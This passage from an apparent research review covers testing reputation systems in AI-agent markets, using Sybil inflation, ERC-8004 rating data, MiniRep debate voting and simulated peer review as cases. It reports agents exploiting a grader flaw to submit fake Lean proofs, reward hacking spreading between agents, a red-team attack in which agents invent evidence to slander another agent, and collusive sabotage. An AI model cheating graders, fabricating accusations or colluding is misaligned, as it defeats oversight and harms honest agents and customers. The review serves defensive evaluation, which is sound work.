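This slows inflation but does not cap it. If customers require 4 points, the attacker needs 10,000 interactions, which software could complete even though most people could not. In AGNT2, two agents with a direct payment channel can exchange thousands of signed messages and record up to 1,000 interactions in a single transaction. The attacker might then need as few as ten such transactions, plus the deposits for its identities. Whether the formula protects customers depends on its weights and the threshold,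 and Ruan and Zhang leave the weights to later work.

They did not test the growth claim. They classify the system's resistance to Sybil identities as supported by analysis, and none of the ten claims they evaluate concerns reputation. The prototype covers functions such as payments and settlement, but they have not built the data structure that would store reputation scores. They also say that limits on what colluding agents can gain need further work. The growth claim is therefore a design goal, and nobody else can check it numerically without the weights.

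A volume test would be straightforward once the formula is complete. Testers could fix the group at ten agents, increase their interactions from 10 to a million, and plot the scores against the number of interactions on a logarithmic scale. A straight or flattening line would be consistent with the claim. They would then repeat the test with 2, 5, 20 and 50 agents, because the claim applies only once additional partners no longer raise scores. An attacker who can create more identities may gain more from new partners than from extra messages.

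The formula would give little credit to an honest specialist that does thousands of useful jobs for one large customer, because the specialist has few partners. AGNT2 would also freeze the reputation of agents with unusual patterns of trade until someone reviews them. The expected pattern is that a few partners account for most of an agent's interactions, so an even spread counts as suspicious. An honest service with 500 equally active customers could therefore trigger a review. An attacker that knows the expected pattern could imitate it to avoid one.

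### When accepted work has no content

All these tests assume that the successes they count are real. In September 2026, Paglieri and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms*, which shows how acceptance can stop reflecting the work itself. They gave 71 mathematical problems to 100 agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The agents had to write proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check mathematical arguments, and were told not to cheat.

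*Import AI 472* (Clark, 2026) describes a run in which agents correctly solved 37 problems in the first 57 minutes. One agent then discovered a flaw in the automatic grader, and the group "solved" the other 34 over the next 27 minutes. The grader checked the form of each submission but did not fully verify that it proved the intended statement (Kumari, 2026, *Can AI agents police each other?*). Each accepted proof entered a shared library, where other agents could study the method.

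The reports of the experiment contain no mention of a reputation score, but one that counted accepted proofs would have credited the group with all 71 problems, when only 37 of the solutions (52%) were real. The rate of accepted proofs also nearly doubled after the discovery, from 0.65 to 1.26 a minute, so a score based on recent output would have risen as the quality of that output fell sharply.

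Giving more credit for hard tasks would have made this worse, because the problem set included unsolved mathematical questions and a difficulty-weighted score would have rewarded fake answers to these most. Before the grader's flaw was discovered, a pass on a hard problem was strong evidence of mathematical ability. Afterwards, an agent could pass without that ability, and honest agents that refused to exploit the flaw were less likely to pass than those that cheated. The flaw therefore lowered the likelihood ratio of a pass, possibly below 1, in which case a pass would count against an agent.

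The inflated records also harmed other agents, because an accepted submission permanently closed a problem and agents working on genuine proofs could no longer earn credit for it. Clark reports that 9% of the agents exploited the flaw readily and another 5% joined in after hesitating, partly because they kept losing problems to agents that cheated. Another 24% refused and raised the alarm, while 62% never noticed. According to tbreak, a technology site, the researchers saw the same split in independent runs. The agents that objected could not remove the false proofs or dispute the credit.

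An inflation test should therefore recheck a sample of accepted work with a stricter method that the agents cannot see or influence. If the share that passes falls as volume rises, the score is measuring the grader's weaknesses. The honest file converter is a different problem, because its work is real but uninformative. A better grader would catch the false proofs but still count every file conversion, so the two problems need different remedies.

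An acceptance mark can also change how other agents behave. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) gave agents programming problems with a faulty test that they could pass only by breaking the rules. Among team members that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Stating in the record that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced the share that copied the cheat only from 96% to 68%. The effect depended on the model. Claude Opus 5.5, made by Anthropic, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

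These results complicate the volume test, which assumes the agent's quality stays the same. If agents can see each other's accepted work, a busier market shows them more examples of cheating, and they may behave worse as the test goes on. In Vaid's experiments, of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%. Testers who want to isolate the effect of volume should therefore start a fresh copy of the agent for the held-out tasks. They should also run the test without the restart, since a real customer would hire the agent with whatever habits it had picked up.

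## What have a live red-team exercise and field data shown?

Microsoft Research attacked a working platform for AI agents and reported the results in April 2026. The testers knew who the attacker was, but they did not report how often the attack worked. Other researchers have studied the public ratings in ERC-8004, a set of blockchain registries for agents. The records contain more than 150,000 ratings, but nobody knows for certain which are dishonest.

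### Microsoft's test platform

Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes attacks on an internal platform with more than 100 agents. Each agent acted for a person, ran on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 or a GPT-5-class model, and had persistent memory. A timer activated each agent every few minutes, so it could act without a request. The agents could post in a public forum, send private messages, transfer currency and trade goods.

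Agents' reputation scores came from each other's upvotes and downvotes, and agents with low scores lost access to certain tools. The platform also made agents wait 30 minutes between posts. By the time the attacks started, the agents had weeks of conversation history and relationships with each other, which most simulations leave out.

### Borrowing a trusted agent's reputation

In one test, the attacker wanted to turn the network against an agent without being identified. Microsoft Research calls the attacker Alice and the target Charlie. Alice first manipulated a third agent, Bob, which had a good reputation, into posting a false warning that Charlie was behaving suspiciously. Alice then nudged a few other agents to upvote the post and add comments with invented evidence. This made the post more visible, and more agents joined in, although Alice never posted anything in the forum.

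The post drew many upvotes and 299 comments from 42 agents. Some agents made up details, such as a claim that Charlie had been "probing for access permissions". The person Bob acted for had neither written nor approved the post, and nothing in the forum activity pointed to Alice.

Bob alone wrote 108 of the comments, or 36%. The other 41 agents wrote fewer than five each on average, so the number of comments greatly overstated how many agents supported the claim. The 42 agents' opinions were also not all independent, because many were reacting to evidence that others had invented.

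This attack differs from the slander in most simulations, where the attacker's own accounts submit the false ratings. Alice needed no fake accounts, so a defence that only looks for Sybil identities could have missed the attack. Giving more weight to agents with good reputations might have made it worse, because Bob had a good reputation.

However, Microsoft Research does not report Charlie's score before and after the attack, or whether Charlie lost access to any tools. The upvotes went to Bob's post, so if the platform scores agents by the votes on their own posts, the attack may have raised Bob's reputation and left Charlie's unchanged. The test shows that a false claim can win support from many agents, but not that this support can push an agent's score below a threshold.

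### How often would the attack work?

Microsoft Research doesn't say how many attempts the testers made, so the success rate for this test is unknown. The 95% confidence interval would run from 2.5% to 100% if they succeeded on their only attempt, and from about 0.1% to 25% if they succeeded once in 20 attempts.

Even an attack that rarely works can be dangerous if the attacker can easily repeat it. An attack that works 5% of the time has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 independent attempts. A platform's operator would therefore want to know both the success rate and how many attempts an attacker could make before someone noticed.

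The test also had no comparison runs, so it is unclear how much Bob's reputation mattered. Testers could measure this by repeating the test with a newcomer posting the same claim. They could also measure the effect of the early support by having Bob post the claim without anyone nudging the other agents.

They would also need to control how many messages the agents see. *Peer-Voted LLM-Agent Stress Tests Find Feed-Induced Lexical Convergence* (2026) points out that coordinated campaigns often reach more readers and send more messages than a single source. In its tests on language-model agents, spreading messages across several sources had no reliable advantage when exposure was equal. Alice's campaign may therefore have worked mainly because the post was so visible, and less because many agents seemed to agree.

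Some red-team exercises deliberately omit success rates. In February 2026, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues invited twenty AI researchers to attack a small group of agents over two weeks for *Agents of Chaos*. The agents ran on Kimi K2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, and had email accounts, persistent memory and the ability to run commands on their own virtual machines. The researchers found at least ten significant security breaches, and the failures they list include agents passing libellous claims to one another.

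Shapira and colleagues describe their work as a search for counterexamples, since one is enough to prove that a weakness exists. They did not try to estimate failure rates. Searching for counterexamples suits early testing, when nobody yet knows which attacks to count. But the number of breaches depends on how hard and creatively twenty people tried, so it can't show that one platform is safer than another. The setup they describe also has no reputation score, so the study is useful here mainly as an example of method.

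### Agents that resisted

Some agents on Microsoft's platform resisted the attacks. One called the thread about Charlie "a vibes-based witch hunt", but it received more downvotes than upvotes. On a platform that restricts tools for agents with low scores, an honest agent could lose access to them by disagreeing with a majority that is wrong.

The other attacks used a self-spreading message, fake accounts that vouched for each other, and requests for private data sent through an intermediary. Some agents refused to trust the fake accounts, and one replied that having many accounts vouch for something doesn't prove it can be trusted.

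Resistance also spread between agents. One agent wrote a manifesto about privacy that became a top post, and others later repeated its language when they refused attacks that had worked before. Microsoft Research credits the manifesto with improving resistance more broadly. This is plausible, but it is hard to separate the manifesto's effect from that of the agents' other experiences without a comparison group that never saw the post.

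This makes repeated testing on a live platform difficult, because the agents can learn from each attack. If an attack works once and later fails, the platform may have become safer in general, or the agents may just remember the first attack. Testers could avoid this problem by saving a copy of the platform, including the agents' memories, and restoring it before each attempt.

### What ERC-8004 records

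*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* covers the ERC-8004 records on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base from when the records began in early 2026 until 13 May. They include 173,473 agents and about 155,000 pieces of feedback.

Most of these agents were not working services. Only 3% on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid registration file that listed at least one service. Ratings were also scarce on Ethereum and BNB Smart Chain, where about 5% of registered agents had any feedback, compared with 56% on Base. A separate analysis by OB-David, *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, also found that about 95% of Ethereum's agents had no reviewers by 9 June.

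*ERC-8004* is a public Ethereum standard whose designers expected Sybil attacks. An older draft limited scores to between 0 and 100 and required an agent to authorise each account that wanted to rate it. According to the draft, authorisation would only partly reduce spam, since the owner of a fake agent can authorise their own accounts. It would have made it harder for strangers to slander an agent, but it might also have let agents shut out unhappy customers. The deployed version has neither restriction. Both versions leave it to other services to work out which reviewers deserve trust, and the May study found that no such service had yet emerged.

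### How the study flagged Sybil reviewers

*Tempting the Agent* (2026) distinguishes an agent's protocol identity (its entry on the blockchain) from its economic identity (the person or company behind it). ERC-8004 records only the protocol identity, so researchers looking for Sybil identities have to infer which accounts have the same owner.

*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* did this by identifying the first account to fund each reviewer and grouping reviewers whose funding led back to the same source. A new blockchain account usually needs some currency to pay its first fee, so another account has to send it some. For example, if an owner sends a few cents to account A, and A passes some to account B, both A and B belong to the owner's group. The rule also connects reviewers on different networks if the same address funded them. It ignores funding from smart contracts, which are programs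 on the blockchain, because many unrelated people may use the same one.

The study counted reviewers in these groups as Sybil and recalculated every agent's score without their feedback:

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Feedback flagged | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
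| Rated agents with any flagged feedback | 26.4% | 81.4% | 96.2% |
| Rated agents left with no feedback after removal | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

The share of reviewers flagged is a poor measure of the damage. Ethereum had a higher share than BNB Smart Chain, but its flagged reviewers wrote less than half of the feedback, and most rated agents received none from them. On BNB Smart Chain, about 45 flagged accounts wrote nearly all of the feedback.

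### Did the flagged feedback inflate scores?

When an agent had both flagged and unflagged feedback, the researchers could compare its score with and without the flagged part. On Ethereum, flagged feedback had raised the median score of these agents by 11.0 points. The increase was 15.9 points for agents with a valid file and a listed service, which are the ones a customer might hire.

On the other two networks, flagged feedback had lowered the median score by 9.1 points on BNB Smart Chain and 0.2 on Base. Owners inflating their own agents' scores would not alone explain this. Some of the flagged feedback could be slander or automated ratings with no clear purpose. The comparison leaves out agents that had only flagged feedback, which are the large majority of affected agents on both networks.

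Part of the difference may come from how the scores are calculated. ERC-8004 lets reviewers record different measurements in the same field, so a 1 can mean "this agent is reachable" while an 80 means "this agent does good work". If an agent has a flagged rating of 80 for quality and an unflagged 1 for being reachable, its average is 40.5. Removing the flagged rating drops the average to 1, even if both reviewers were honest. A more reliable test would compare only ratings that measure the same thing.

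### How much depends on the flagging rule?

A shared source of money suggests, but doesn't prove, that accounts have the same owner. Cryptocurrency exchanges often pay many customers from one ordinary account, so two strangers who used the same exchange could have the same first funder. A company might also fund several accounts that give honest ratings. The rule as described excludes smart contracts but makes no exception for either case.

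The rule can also miss real groups. In the study, one operator on Base used a smart contract to fund 80 reviewer accounts. Each account gave a score of 100 to ten agents, and 79 of the accounts never made another transaction. This is among the study's clearest signs of coordination, but the main rule ignores funding from smart contracts, so it would not have connected the accounts through their shared funding.

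The rule's error rate can't be calculated because nobody knows the true owners. The study also doesn't report how its results would change under a stricter rule. But its published figures allow some rough checks.

On BNB Smart Chain, a single group of 20 accounts wrote 21,863 pieces of feedback, about three-quarters of the network's total. If these accounts belonged to an honest monitoring service, the share of feedback flagged would fall from 96% to about 22%. The share of rated agents left with no feedback after flagged feedback is removed would change much less, because the group rated only 312 agents. That share was 77.9% in the study, and it would still be at least 70.6% if all 312 agents had their feedback restored.

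On Base, 93.8% of reviewers had never made the type of payment that x402 uses, to any recipient. This is a second sign of unreliable feedback, and it does not depend on the funding rule. The funding rule flagged 90.6% of the same reviewers, so at least 84.4% fail both checks, and requiring both would lower the flagged share only slightly. Some of these reviewers may still be honest users of free services, but the overlap makes it less likely that the funding rule alone produced the result.

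Random errors could have a larger effect on the share of agents left without feedback, because one honest review removes an agent from that group. If four flagged accounts have rated an agent and each flag has a 10% chance of being wrong, there is only a 66% chance that the agent has no honest feedback. The average rated agent on Base has 4.3 pieces of feedback, so the true share of agents without honest feedback could be well below 86.8%. But in practice, errors would probably affect whole groups at once, such as all the customers of one exchange.

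A fuller check would repeat the analysis without known exchanges and platforms, then count only groups of at least five or ten accounts. It could also require similar behaviour, such as identical scores in the same order. Testers could measure the rule's errors by running it on a test network where they know who owns each account.

### What does it cost to cross a threshold?

The study also calculated the cost of raising an agent's average to 90 out of 100, using the threshold formula and the fees that reviewers had paid. The median cost was $0.055 on Ethereum, $0.0042 on BNB Smart Chain and $0.0027 on Base. These are the median fees for one piece of feedback, because the median agent needed only one more perfect rating.

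Changing an agent's score costs slightly more if the agent has a longer record. Raising the score of the agent in the earlier example, which has nine ratings that average 80, would cost about 50 cents on Ethereum and 2.4 cents on Base.

These low costs are a firmer finding than the share of dishonest reviewers, because they hardly depend on which reviewers are Sybil. If all the flagged feedback were removed, many agents would have no ratings, and a single perfect rating would give each of them an average of 100.

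The potential gain is harder to estimate. On Base, agents whose payments the researchers could trace had received a median of $0.70, or 259 times the cost of the attack. But that is an agent's total income, not the extra income a better score would bring, and the researchers did not establish whether manipulated scores led to financial losses. The attack also works only on customers who use the plain average of all feedback. *AgentValve* (2026) cites the same costs in proposing payment limits for such markets.

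### Using field data to set attacker budgets

Testers can use these measurements to replace guesses in their simulations, starting with the attacker's budget. At the median fees, $10 pays for about 180 ratings on Ethereum, 2,400 on BNB Smart Chain or 3,700 on Base. Opening accounts costs a small amount more. A simulation that gives an attacker only ten ratings would therefore be far too weak a test.

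The groups in the study also show how attackers might spend their budgets. The fees below are the number of ratings multiplied by each network's median fee:

| Network | Accounts | Ratings | Agents rated | Most common score | Estimated fees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethereum | 9 | 90 | 3 | 100 | $5 |
| BNB Smart Chain | 20 | 21,863 | 312 | 70 | $92 |
| Base | 80 | 800 | 10 per account | 100 | $2 |

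The Ethereum group's figures imply that all nine accounts rated the same three agents, a little over three times each on average. Each Base account rated ten agents once. Limiting each reviewer to one rating per agent would have cut the Ethereum group's 90 ratings to 27 but removed none of the Base group's 800, so a simulation should include both patterns.

The BNB Smart Chain group submitted 6,295 ratings in its busiest 24 hours, or one every four to five minutes per account. If each account had to wait 30 minutes between ratings, as it would between posts on Microsoft's platform, the group's 20 accounts could submit at most 960 a day, and the owner would need 132 accounts to keep up the original pace. Testers could use this calculation to decide how many accounts to give an attacker when testing a rate limit.

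Field data can also make the simulated honest population more realistic. Rated agents had an average of 2.0 pieces of feedback on Ethereum, 4.3 on Base and 6.8 on BNB Smart Chain. If every simulated agent starts with 200 honest ratings, the attack will look much harder than it was on these networks. Reviewers on Ethereum submitted an average of 4.9 ratings each. *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (2026) contains 980 ratings from 197 accounts, a similar average of 5.0.

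Errors in the flagging rule could also affect which records testers treat as honest. Testers could run the simulation once with all the recorded feedback as the honest population and once with only the unflagged part. If a defence works in both runs, its success probably doesn't depend on how accurately the rule identifies Sybil accounts.

A careful owner could avoid the rule by funding each account separately, so the flagged accounts are not a complete sample of attackers. Simulated attackers based only on flagged accounts would be unusually easy to catch. The observed budgets may also be too low for a market where scores matter more. An owner who spends $5 to promote an agent that earns cents might spend much more if the agent could win large contracts. Testers should start with the observed groups and increase the budget until the defence fails.

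The data also go out of date quickly. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports 418,959 pieces of feedback on Base on 3 August, more than three times the May total. On BNB Smart Chain it reports only 11,705, fewer than half of the 29,444 in the May study. Reviewers can withdraw feedback, but the registry keeps the original record, so the drop is probably because the two studies collected or counted the data differently. Jin and colleagues used summary figures from a public registry service, while the earlier researchers gathered individual records from the blockchains. Testers who use either dataset should report its source and date, and check whether their results hold with the other.

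## How is testing extended when reputation gives votes or access?

Some systems use reputation to decide how much an agent's vote counts, how much of a shared budget it may spend, or whether it may take part. An attacker then wants a particular decision, and a high score is only a means of getting it. Testers should therefore count an attack as successful when the attackers get the decision they wanted and would not have got it without the attack.

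Measures of how far scores moved can miss this. Suppose three agents answer honestly for months, earn high scores, and then use them to push through one false answer. Nobody inflated a score, so collusive gain would show nothing wrong. Another group might raise its scores by 0.2 and still lose every vote. To measure capture, testers can run the same decisions with and without the attack:

decision capture rate = decisions that switch to the attackers' choice / decisions attacked

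If attackers target 50 votes and get the result they want in 20, but 8 of those would have gone the same way without the attack, the capture rate is 12/50, or 24%.

### When three agents outvote seven

In *MiniRep*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied attacks on multi-agent debate, in which several agents answer the same question and a system combines their answers. In their example, ten agents have to find the centre of the circle x² − 6x + y² + 2y = 9. Seven honest agents correctly answer (3, −1), while three malicious agents with excellent records all answer (3, 1).

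If three malicious agents each vote with weight a and seven honest agents each vote with weight b, the false answer wins when 3a is greater than 7b, which means a/b is above 7/3, or about 2.33. For example, malicious agents with weights of 0.90 total 2.70. The honest agents win with weights of 0.40, which total 2.80, but lose with weights of 0.38, which total 2.66.

Restricting the vote to the most reputable agents makes it easier for malicious agents to capture. Most of the reputation methods in Zhang and colleagues' tests let only the seven agents with the highest weights vote. If the three malicious agents are among them, only four honest agents can vote, and the malicious agents win once their average weight exceeds 4/3 of the honest voters' average, down from 7/3 when all ten agents vote. For example, malicious agents with weights of 0.90 would beat honest agents with weights of 0.65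 by 2.70 to 2.60, but would lose by 4.55 to 2.70 if all ten voted.

An agent's influence also depends on the formula that converts its score into voting weight. Under the Beta rule, weight is proportional to score. MiniRep, the researchers' own system, uses a much steeper formula. An agent whose long-term records are about 10% better than a rival's gets about 2.3 times the rival's weight, other things being equal. A vote based on these weights alone would be easy to capture, so before the vote, a small language model estimates whether each answer is correct and a second model checks for signs of manipulation. A poor or suspicious answer loses weight however good the agent's record is. MiniRep also limits the combined weight of agents that run on the same model, so three equal copies together count for about 1.11 agents.

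### Testing MiniRep with seven attacks

Zhang and colleagues tested MiniRep on 100 tasks each in emotion labelling, competition mathematics and programming. Three of the ten agents were malicious, and they used seven attacks:

- All three give the same random wrong answer.
- They search for the wrong answer likely to have the most effect.
- They write different proposals that support the same wrong conclusion.
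- They behave honestly for 30 tasks and then attack on every task.
- They behave honestly for 30 tasks, after which only some of them attack at a time.
- They change one arithmetic operation in an honest answer.
- They change one number or boundary value in an honest answer.

The researchers also varied the mix of models and the choice of malicious agents, creating 112 attack conditions for each kind of task. The table shows the average share of correct answers.

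| Method | Mathematics, no attack | Mathematics, attacked | Programming, no attack | Programming, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal votes | 59.3% | 43.8% | 79.5% | 51.8% |
| EigenTrust | 56.0% | 42.0% | 76.5% | 77.9% |
| Beta rule | 55.3% | 54.4% | 76.8% | 73.9% |
| MiniRep | 66.8% | 62.0% | 77.8% | 78.2% |

MiniRep did best under attack in both programming and emotion labelling, but its lead over EigenTrust in programming was tiny. Its results on emotion labelling depended on whether partly correct answers earned credit.

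Two other measures track decision capture more closely. In mathematics, malicious answers reached the vote on 51% of attacked tasks with MiniRep and 31% with the Beta rule. When at least one did, the final answer matched it 26% of the time with MiniRep and 41% with the Beta rule. Multiplying these averages suggests that a malicious answer became the final answer on roughly 13% of attacked tasks with either method.

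The second measure counts tasks that the group got right without the attack and wrong with it. This happened on 8.9% of attacked mathematics tasks with MiniRep, 5.8% with the Beta rule and 19.9% with equal votes. MiniRep gave more correct answers overall than the Beta rule, but the attackers also turned more correct answers into wrong ones, perhaps partly because more were correct without the attack.

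Building up a good record first did not help the attackers much. In programming tests with seven strong and three weak agents, MiniRep scored 81% to 82% when the malicious agents behaved well for 30 tasks and then attacked on every task. The Beta rule scored 75% to 80%, and equal votes scored 45% to 48%. Reputation still helped because every method that used it received an estimate of each answer's quality after the task, so the attackers soon began to lose voting weight. Across both build-up attacks, MiniRep beat the best alternative in five of eight conditions, tied in two and lost in one. It won by one to three tasks out of 100, and the researchers did not test whether these differences were statistically significant.

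The tests left out some difficulties of a real debate. The agents never discussed their answers, and MiniRep had data on which agents shared a model. Its combined detector flagged only about 35% of malicious mathematics answers and 10% of malicious programs, so much of the protection probably came from the quality estimates. The attackers also had no access to the models that screened their answers. A harder test would let them query the small language model and submit only wrong answers that it accepts.

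### When scores decide who may take part

Reputation can also control access. *When Reviews Gate Access* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) simulates this in academic peer review, where authors judge their competitors' papers. For 2027, ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, counts only authors with accepted papers at major venues as qualified reviewers. An author whose paper scores low can therefore lose both a publication and a say over other people's papers. An agent marketplace where only well-rated agents may judge newcomers would create similar incentives.

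In the main simulation, 500 scripted agents write and review papers over 20 rounds. Four reviewers score each paper, and the top 27% in each field are accepted. A colluding reviewer gives an ally's paper the top score. A saboteur slanders a competitor by scoring their paper two levels too low. Each dishonest score has a 1% chance of being audited, and a reviewer caught this way cannot submit papers for two rounds.

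Collusion and sabotage do different kinds of damage. For every 1% of reviews that were dishonest, collusion changed 4.4% of the list of accepted papers and sabotage changed 0.7%. But sabotage lowered the correlation between scores and true quality by 0.20, while collusion left it almost unchanged. Testers who checked only this correlation would have missed the collusion.

Sabotage and collusion also reinforce each other. A saboteur can free a place on the list by getting a paper removed, but cannot choose which paper replaces it. If 100 rejected papers are equally likely to take the place and the saboteur wrote two of them, it has a 2% chance of benefiting. If it belongs to a ring of five colluding agents with two such papers each, the ring has a 10% chance, with the same risk of an audit. In the simulations, ring members marked outsiders down more often than other reviewers did, by 12 to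 23 percentage points.

Sabotage increases further when scores affect future access. With a fixed limit on submissions, reviewers sabotaged 10% of the time, and total quality of accepted papers fell by 1.5%. When authors with better past scores could submit more papers, reviewers sabotaged 61% of the time and total quality fell by 13.5%.

### Does a larger pool protect the system?

A ring gains most when its members often review each other. Li and colleagues measure this with an exposure index, the expected number of allies among a paper's reviewers:

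E = R × m / (A − 1)

Here R is the number of reviewers per paper, m is the number of allies the author has, and A is the size of the reviewer pool. If the conference assigns reviewers at random, the chance that at least one is an ally lies between 1 − e^(−E) and E. In a ring of 20, each author has 19 allies. With four reviewers per paper, the formulas give:

| Reviewer pool | Exposure index | Chance of at least one ally |
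|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.55 | 87% |
| 100 | 0.77 | 58% |
| 1,000 | 0.076 | 7.4% |
| 10,000 | 0.0076 | 0.76% |

An ally's top score changes the decision only for papers near the cut-off, about 31% of those that receive such a score. In a pool of 10,000, collusion should therefore get about 0.24% of the ring's papers accepted, and the simulation gave almost exactly that figure.

A large pool offers no such protection if reviewers can ask for particular papers. If m allies each request a paper and the conference grants each request with probability π, the chance that at least one of them reviews it is at least 1 − (1 − π)^m, however large the pool is. With 19 allies and a 10% chance of each request succeeding, this is 86%. In the simulated pool of 10,000, the ring won 43% of its papers through collusion when the conference granted 10% of requests, and 71% when it granted 30%. To keep the chance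 of an ally reviewing the paper below 10%, the conference would have to grant fewer than 0.55% of requests. Testing with random assignment can therefore hide this weakness, just as random partners can in a collusion test.

The index also worked when agents chose their own allies. Agents allowed up to 150 allies formed about 100 alliances each in pools of 250 to 1,000, but the total quality of accepted papers fell by 18.3% in the pool of 250 and by only 2.7% in the pool of 1,000. A curve fitted to pools of 50 to 250 predicted well how the accepted list changed in pools of 500 and 1,000.

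Access rules can also make an early advantage last. When only qualified agents could review and sabotage was possible, agents that started out qualified had 0.316 papers accepted per round, compared with 0.287 for the rest. Without sabotage or collusion, the figures were almost equal, at 0.285 and 0.282. Testers should therefore run the exercise long enough to see whether attackers can keep newcomers out.

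### What language-model agents added

Li and colleagues then replaced the scripted agents with language models, either DeepSeek V4.1 Flash or Qwen3.7-Flash. In each game, 50 agents played ten rounds, and ten of the agents were split into two rings of five. The table shows how often reviewers took an opportunity for sabotage under the fixed submission limit.

| Model | Outside the rings | Ring members pursuing the ring's success | Ring members pursuing only their own |
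|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 12% | 75% | 39% |
| Qwen | 13% | 30% | 26% |

Ring members still sabotaged outsiders more often even when the researchers told them to count only their own papers. Scripted agents with the same individual goal did not, so the payoffs alone do not explain the behavior. The instructions may have contributed, because they told members that they belonged to an informal alliance and listed their allies' papers. Testers could check this by varying how they describe the group. Qwen's results also need caution because the Qwen agents acting as authors asked for more than their budget or submission limit allowed in at least half of their decisions.

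Among DeepSeek agents, the total quality of accepted papers was 8% higher with sabotage than in honest games under the fixed limit. One likely reason is that authors submitted nothing in 7% of their decisions, down from 13%. Testers who looked only at this total could have mistaken the attack for an improvement.

### A protocol for voting on shared knowledge

Johnson's deliberative curation protocol, the voting system for a shared knowledge base, also uses reputation to decide which agents may review or challenge entries. The voting weight combines two scores:

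w = γ × r + (1 − γ) × t

Here r is the agent's Beta score, t is its EigenTrust score, and γ sets the balance between them. The protocol also sets a minimum and a maximum weight. If the maximum is less than 7/3 times the minimum, three agents can never outvote seven who agree, whatever their records. But such a narrow range would give reliable agents little extra influence.

A new entry normally takes a fast track and is included if no established agent objects within a few hours. An objection leads to a discussion and a weighted vote, in which votes stay hidden until voting closes. If the result is unclear, an arbiter decides. Agents that break the rules face sanctions that escalate from warnings to limits on activity, suspension and finally a ban. Agents that seem to be malfunctioning go into a temporary quarantine.

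Johnson's simulation covered only part of this:

| Part of the protocol | What the simulation did |
|---|---|
| Reputation-weighted votes | Tested them |
| Hidden votes | Tested them |
| Discussion before voting | Replaced it with a simple gain in accuracy |
| Quarantine | Did not measure its separate effect |
| Graduated sanctions | Included them, but no agent triggered one |
| Limit on challenges per agent | Included it, but no agent reached it |
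| Fast track | Left it out |
| Arbitration | Left it out |

The protocol's advantage over majority voting was therefore shown only in a test of the formal vote. Hiding the votes contributed most to that advantage. In the milder of the two scenarios, 82.6% of accepted entries were good. This fell to 74.4% when agents could see each other's votes and to 79.4% when all votes counted equally. When votes were visible, a trusted attacker could sway the agents that copy the most reputable voter.

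Removing the sanctions changed nothing, as expected when no agent had triggered one. But the paper also reports that 3% to 7% of honest or malfunctioning agents received serious sanctions. These statements contradict each other, so the percentages can't be used as an error rate.

The fast track may be the easiest part to capture, because an attacker needs only a few hours without an objection and doesn't need any votes. Testers could submit false entries on obscure topics, or flood the queue with harmless entries first, and count how many false entries get through.

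Johnson also replayed 1,670 decisions from Community Notes, the system that lets users of X add context to posts. The protocol matched 98.9% of them, and a majority vote matched 99.1%. But the raters were people and the replay did not include a staged attack, so it is weak evidence about capture by AI agents.

### What do protective rules cost?

Rules that keep attackers out can also make a system less useful to everyone else. Aiersilan and Savitt (2026), in *Soft-Label Governance for Distributional Safety in Multi-Agent Systems*, measured this cost with a simulator called SWARM. It gives each interaction a probability p of being beneficial, where many systems would only label it good or bad. SWARM first combines signals such as task progress and the number of corrections into a score v between −1 and 1, and then calculates:

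p = 1 / (1 + e^(−2v))

A score of 0.5 gives a probability, p, of 0.73. Toxicity is the average of 1 − p over all accepted interactions. If three accepted interactions have probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, toxicity is 0.30, even though all three would be labelled good with a cut-off of 0.5. The researchers compared toxicity with welfare, the total value that the agents gained.

The experiments changed one rule at a time and used five random seeds for each setting. The circuit breaker in the table suspends agents whose recent toxicity exceeds a limit.

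| Rule | Change | Toxicity | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction tax | From 0% to 30% | 0.294 to 0.313 | 136 to 72 |
| Random audits | From none to half of interactions | 0.299 to 0.300 | 112 to 107 |
| Reputation decay | From none to 30% per period | 0.292 to 0.303 | 118 to 108 |
| Charge for expected harm | From none to the full amount | 0.315 to 0.315 | 262 to −68 |
| Circuit breaker | Limit lowered from 0.80 to 0.35 | 0.327 to 0.300 | 147 to 109 |
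| Circuit breaker | Limit lowered from 0.35 to 0.20 | 0.300 to 0.335 | 109 to 38 |

Only the circuit breaker reduced toxicity. Lowering its limit from 0.80 to 0.35 cut toxicity by 8% and welfare by 26%, but lowering it further made both worse. SWARM can also penalise pairs of agents that interact unusually often. Aiersilan and Savitt used this collusion detection in one scenario but did not run that scenario without it, so its effect is unknown.

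They also report that a market with strict rules had 40% less welfare than one without rules, and the same toxicity. The strict market had a higher share of badly behaved agents and used different payoffs, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the rules. The results for single rules are better evidence of how much each rule reduces welfare.

Two attack scenarios show why testers need more than one measure. In one, some agents stayed just below the limit for suspension. This market had the highest welfare, 355, but its toxicity was also high, at 0.353. In the other, the market shut down after an early wave of attacks, which ended all interactions. Its toxicity was only 0.308 because the measure counts only accepted interactions. An attacker who wanted to close the market would have succeeded, so testers should also measure how much access honest agents lose.

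Most of the scripted agents could not adapt to the rules. A tax reduced their earnings, but they could not respond by doing better work, so these results are weak evidence about agents that learn. In a separate simulation, Aiersilan and Savitt combined the full charge for harm with an acceptance threshold that adjusted over time. Toxicity fell by 34%, and welfare recovered strongly.

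## Which defences have been tested, and what can be proved about them?

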